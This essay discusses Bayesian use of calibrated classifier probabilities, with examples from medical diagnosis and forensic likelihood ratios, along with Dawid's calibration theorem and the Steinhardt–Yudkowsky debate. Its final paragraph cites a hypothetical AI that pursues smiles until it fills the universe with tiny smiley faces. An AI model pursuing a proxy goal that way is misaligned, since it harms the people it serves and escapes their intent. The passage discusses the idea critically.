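A doctor often has information that the classifier lacks. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a patient a 20% chance of cancer based on an X-ray, but the doctor has also felt a lump. If, among patients with that score, lumps are six times as common in those with cancer as in those without, the odds of cancer rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. The 20% is still right for patients with that score as a whole, but the doctor knows that this patient belongs to the smaller group who also have a lump.

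The restriction to patients with the same score matters. Overall, lumps may be six times as common in patients with cancer as in those without it, but if the X-ray usually shows the lumps too, the ratio among patients with the same score might be only 2. The right probability is then 33%, and a doctor who multiplied the odds by 6 would count part of the evidence twice. Medical studies are more likely to report the overall ratio than the one she needs.

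The extra information may be a report from a second classifier. Suppose two classifiers each report 0.25 for half the cases and 0.75 for the other half, and both are calibrated. If both report 0.75, the right probability depends on how their reports are related:

| Relationship between the classifiers | Probability when both report 0.75 |
|---|---|
| They disagree in a quarter of cases, all of them positive | 0.67 |
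| They always agree | 0.75 |
| Their reports are independent within each class | 0.90 |
| All four pairs of reports are equally common, and half the cases where they disagree are positive | 1 |

The last row is an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado in which two reports of 0.25 guarantee a negative. The average report is then 0.25 when the true probability is 0, and an average of 0.75 is also wrong. Averaging still improves the Brier score, from 0.188 for each classifier to 0.156, but recalibrating the average would lower it to 0.125. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that an average of calibrated reports can be calibrated only if it keeps all the information about the class that the separate reports provide.

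A Bayesian with two classifiers therefore needs a record of how they behave together. Recalibrating their average can make it worse when data are limited. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two classifiers for German credit data, and recalibrating the average on separate cases raised its log loss from 0.52 to 0.75.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

Forensic experts often report a likelihood ratio for a juror to combine with her own prior odds. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that nothing in Bayesian decision theory justifies this. Under Bayes' rule, a juror's new odds are her prior odds times her own likelihood ratio. The theory is about keeping one person's beliefs consistent, and it doesn't require her to use someone else's number.

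The expert's ratio can differ from the juror's because "the suspect is innocent" covers many scenarios, and the ratio depends on how plausible each one is. Suppose a crime-scene trace is certain to match the suspect if he left it. An unrelated man would match with probability 1 in 1,000, and the suspect's brother with probability 1 in 10. An expert who considers only unrelated men reports a ratio of 1,000. If the suspect is innocent, the brother might have done it. A juror who puts that chance at 1% should use a ratio of about 500, and one who puts it at 20% should use 48. Lund and Iyer add that experts must also choose a statistical model, and that even professional statisticians can't identify one correct choice.

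*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives an example from a real murder case, with some details changed. Police found a zip pull tab in the defendant's garden that was consistent with the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered five million such zips for the state. To calculate a ratio, someone has to guess how many other pull tabs there were. If there were 100 times as many others as consistent ones, a random tab had a 1 in 101 chance of being consistent, and the ratio is 101. If there were ten times as many, the ratio is 11.

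In Cuellar's calculation, the prior odds that the tab came from the jacket are 1 divided by the number of all other tabs, so the guess cancels out and the final odds are 1 to 5,000,000 either way. But a juror who multiplies her own prior odds by the expert's 101 gets a result that depends on a number nobody knows.

In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018), Gittelson, Berger and colleagues reply that Lund and Iyer attack a practice that nobody follows or advocates. They write that everyone agrees experts should not impose their ratios on others, and that the best current practice is to present the ratio with its basis. That may describe good practice, but Cuellar does recommend that judges and jurors use the expert's ratio directly.

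A Bayesian juror can get around the difficulty by treating the reported ratio as an observation. Her own ratio is then the probability that the expert would report this number if the suspect left the trace, divided by the probability that the expert would report it if he didn't. If she believes that the expert's ratios are calibrated, her ratio equals the reported one, and she can adopt it for the same reason she would adopt a calibrated probability. Otherwise she has to correct it. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of a billion, but laboratory mix-ups produce such a report for one in 1,000 suspects who didn't leave the trace. The juror's ratio can then be at most 1,000, because the probability she divides by is at least 1/1,000.

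This makes the expert's track record essential. Gittelson and colleagues also want experts to give ratios in fields without adequate data, and even for purely subjective opinions. Such a ratio may be a clear statement of what the expert thinks, but without test results a juror has little reason to believe it is calibrated. Cuellar reports that Lund and Iyer have since suggested that experts instead give people the information to form their own ratios informally.

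### One ratio or a range

Lund and Iyer want experts to show how much the ratio depends on their choices. An expert would calculate the ratio under every model that meets a stated standard of reasonableness, report the range, and repeat this for stricter and looser standards. Some Bayesians think it makes no sense to attach uncertainty to the ratio, because the ratio already includes all of the expert's uncertainty.

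Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, support a single number, at least when the uncertainty is about the parameters of a model. Suppose an expert compares two voice recordings, and a small calibration sample leaves two settings of the model equally plausible. Under both, the probability of the observed score is 0.5 if the speakers are the same. If they are different, it is 0.001 under one setting and 0.1 under the other. The ratio is then either 500 or 5, but a court told "between 5 and 500" can't calculate anything from that. The correct method averages the probabilities before dividing:

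0.5 / [(0.001 + 0.1)/2] ≈ 9.9

Averaging the two ratios would give about 250, and averaging their logarithms would give 50. Both exaggerate the evidence.

Brümmer and Swart tested this on scores from a speaker recognition system, with calibration data from only three or ten speakers. They compared it with the usual method, which estimates the parameters and treats the estimates as exact. With three speakers, the usual method was overconfident and the averaged ratio led to clearly fewer wrong decisions. With ten speakers, the two methods differed less.

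The averaged ratio still depends on a prior and on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Brümmer and Swart acknowledge that choosing a prior is hard, and neither method could handle a mild change in the scores between the calibration and test recordings. The averaged ratio is the right one for someone who accepts the same prior and model. A juror who might not accept them can use Lund and Iyer's range to judge how far her own ratio could be from the expert's, so it could be useful for an expert to report both the ratio and the range.

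### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian can doubt a classifier's calibration, but she can't doubt her own without contradicting herself. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event the next day, then learns the outcome. She is coherent, meaning that her probabilities always follow the laws of probability. We can select an endless series of days by any rule that uses only what she knew when she made each forecast, such as "days when she said about 30%". Dawid proves that she must be certain that the share of events that happen on those days will approach her average forecast for them.

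The proof starts from her own opinion that the expected error of each forecast is zero, whatever has happened so far. The errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game with limited stakes, where the average per round approaches zero in the long run.

Suppose she states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual maximum exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 such days was less than one in a billion. Yet she gave probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, so no record can change her mind about that. Correcting her forecasts because of this record would be incoherent, since each forecast already took the record so far into account. Dawid found this hard to accept, because he thinks nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentative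 and revise them after bad results, even though this is incoherent.

In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane blamed the assumptions. They require the forecaster to state in advance how she would react to every possible discovery, which no human can do. If she could, Kadane thought, it would not be unreasonable for her to expect to be calibrated in the infinitely distant future.

According to Dawid, the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because nobody regards it as infallible and its users will change or discard it if it does badly. The same is true of a classifier. A Bayesian can assign any probability to the classifier being miscalibrated, and she stays coherent when she reads its 0.9 as 0.8, because she is correcting the classifier's probability rather than her own. Dawid's theorem implies only that she expects her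 corrected probabilities to be calibrated.

His paper also shows that a simple calibration test can miss a wrong assumption. Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform prior, assumes that days are independent, and reports (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the share of rainy days converges, she will be calibrated even if days are not independent. For example, if each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, it rains on half of all days and her forecasts approach 50%. Looking only at the days after a rainy day would expose the error, because it rains on 80% of those.

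The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticized calibration as a standard in 1985. He argued that in the long run it gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is sure of being calibrated. In the short run, it rewards dishonesty, as the ECE does. A doctor who knows that exactly two of four patients have a disease can guarantee perfect calibration by reporting 0.5 for all four, whatever she believes about each one. Seidenfeld also warned that a calibration curve is useless unless one considers how the questions are connected. If the 40 cases scored 0.9 came from four families with an inherited disease, a Bayesian would learn much less from them than from 40 unrelated cases.

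These are good objections to ranking forecasters by calibration alone, and proper scoring rules avoid the incentive to be dishonest. But the objections don't count against using calibration as a premise. A Bayesian who reads a report of 0.9 needs to know how often cases with that report are positive, rather than how to rank the classifier, and she can learn this from a long record of unrelated cases.

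Philosophers also disagree about what can be inferred about a person from her miscalibration. *The calibration question* suggests that someone who holds that probabilities are personal beliefs could blame a bad record partly on luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that her knowledge was inadequate. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. For a classifier, only how wrong the judgments were matters.

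### Trust without adopting the number

A Bayesian may trust a classifier's decisions even if she wouldn't adopt its probabilities. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions rather than your own, which they call total trust. In their general definition, for any quantity and any value t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

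They developed total trust for "modest" experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. The popular principle that you should adopt an expert's probability becomes inconsistent for such experts, and the usual replacement would let you defer to someone whose opinions you consider worse than useless. A classifier that outputs a single number gives no estimate of its own reliability, so it doesn't raise this problem. Even then, total trust can differ from adopting the number. In *Local Trust*, a forecaster called Alice is overconfident when she says 75%, but whatever the payoffs, you would still do better to let her decide than to decide without hearing her forecast.

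For one yes/no question, total trust requires two things for every threshold t. Among cases with reports of at least t, the share of positives must be at least t, and among cases with reports of at most t, it must be at most t. A calibrated classifier always meets both conditions. So does the following miscalibrated one, which uses four reports equally often:

| Report | Share of positives |
|---|---|
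| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

A Bayesian who knows this table and sees a report of 0.75 should assign a probability of 0.70. But suppose she must decide before seeing the report whether to follow the classifier, and acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.72. On her own she would never act, because the base rate is 0.5. If she followed the classifier, she would act on reports of 0.75 and 0.90. Acting on the reports of 0.75 would lose slightly, since 0.70 is below 0.72, but acting on the reports of 0.90 would gain much more. Following the classifier is at least as good as deciding alone at every other threshold too.

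By Schervish's theorem, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses at different thresholds. If the classifier does at least as well as the Bayesian's own probability at every threshold, she must expect it to score at least as well under every proper rule. If it does worse in some range of thresholds, a rule that puts all its weight there will rank it below her. Dorst and colleagues prove a general version of this, that totally trusting an expert is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own.

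A good result on one proper score is therefore not enough for a Bayesian to accept a classifier's probabilities. Suppose a classifier reports 0.99 for half the cases and 0.01 for the rest, while the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.098, better than the 0.25 from always reporting the base rate. But if acting is worthwhile only when the true probability is above 0.95, someone who trusts the classifier will act on every report of 0.99 and lose on average, while someone who ignores it will not act and will lose nothing. A Bayesian should use this classifier only after correcting its reports.

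### The case for methods without a prior

Bayesians often defend their approach with general arguments that any other way of reasoning is defective. Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, thinks these arguments prove less than people suppose. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Steinhardt would rather match reality than be consistent. He compares worrying about incoherence to telling a stock trader, whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars, to make sure beforehand that no subset of its trades loses money.

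Another argument relies on the complete class theorem. Roughly, for every non-Bayesian method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt objects that the theorem doesn't identify that Bayesian method, and that many Bayesian methods are terrible. In Melluish and colleagues' experiment, a Bayesian method's 90% intervals contained about 15% of the outputs. Steinhardt also doubts that people with different priors can settle everything by sharing likelihood ratios, because there would generally be infinitely many to share.

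His main example of what methods without a prior can do is betting on horses. Before each race, you see the bets of a billion other people. Some procedures guarantee, for any sequence of results, that your average loss will soon be close to that of the best bettor, even though you don't know in advance who that is. If the loss per race is between 0 and 1 and there are n bettors, a standard bound on the gap after T races is √(ln n/(2T)), which is about 0.10 for a billion bettors and 1,000 races. The number of bettors matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. The guarantee is relative to the best bettor, so you may do badly if all the bettors are ignorant.

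Steinhardt notes that ordinary Bayesian updating achieves such a guarantee when the loss is the log score. Suppose a Bayesian gives each of n forecasters a prior weight of 1/n and reports the weighted average of their probabilities, updating the weights after each outcome. The probability the Bayesian gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is then at least 1/n times the probability given by the best forecaster, so the Bayesian's total log penalty is at most ln n higher. For a billion forecasters, that is 20.7, however long the sequence. The guarantee holds even if the prior is false, which partly answers the objection that Bayesians must assume their prior is true.

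Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied in the comments on the essay that Bayesianism is a theory of knowledge, not a collection of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He defended the Dutch book argument on the same grounds, saying that a method that leads to guaranteed losses must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. Another commenter objected that for some useful methods, nobody knows how to write down the probabilities a Bayesian analysis needs.

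The argument for accepting a calibrated report gives the kind of explanation Yudkowsky wants and largely avoids the commenter's objection. A Bayesian may be unable to write down a probability distribution for images or voice recordings, but she needs one only for the classifier's output and the class. Dyrland and colleagues show that this is feasible when the output is one or two numbers. Steinhardt can recommend the classifier for its guarantees and record without asking for such an explanation.

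They disagree more seriously about new conditions. Yudkowsky asked how a method with frequentist guarantees would handle an AI that makes people smile by making them happy until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Steinhardt suggested letting the AI consult its programmers at a small fixed penalty, so that it would consult them whenever it was noticeably uncertain. But he added that no method can solve the problem without assumptions, and that a Bayesian merely gives the bad possibilities a low prior probability. The belief that a classifier is calibrated for cases like this one is also an assumption, and 40 past cases can't test it if the next case comes from new conditions.
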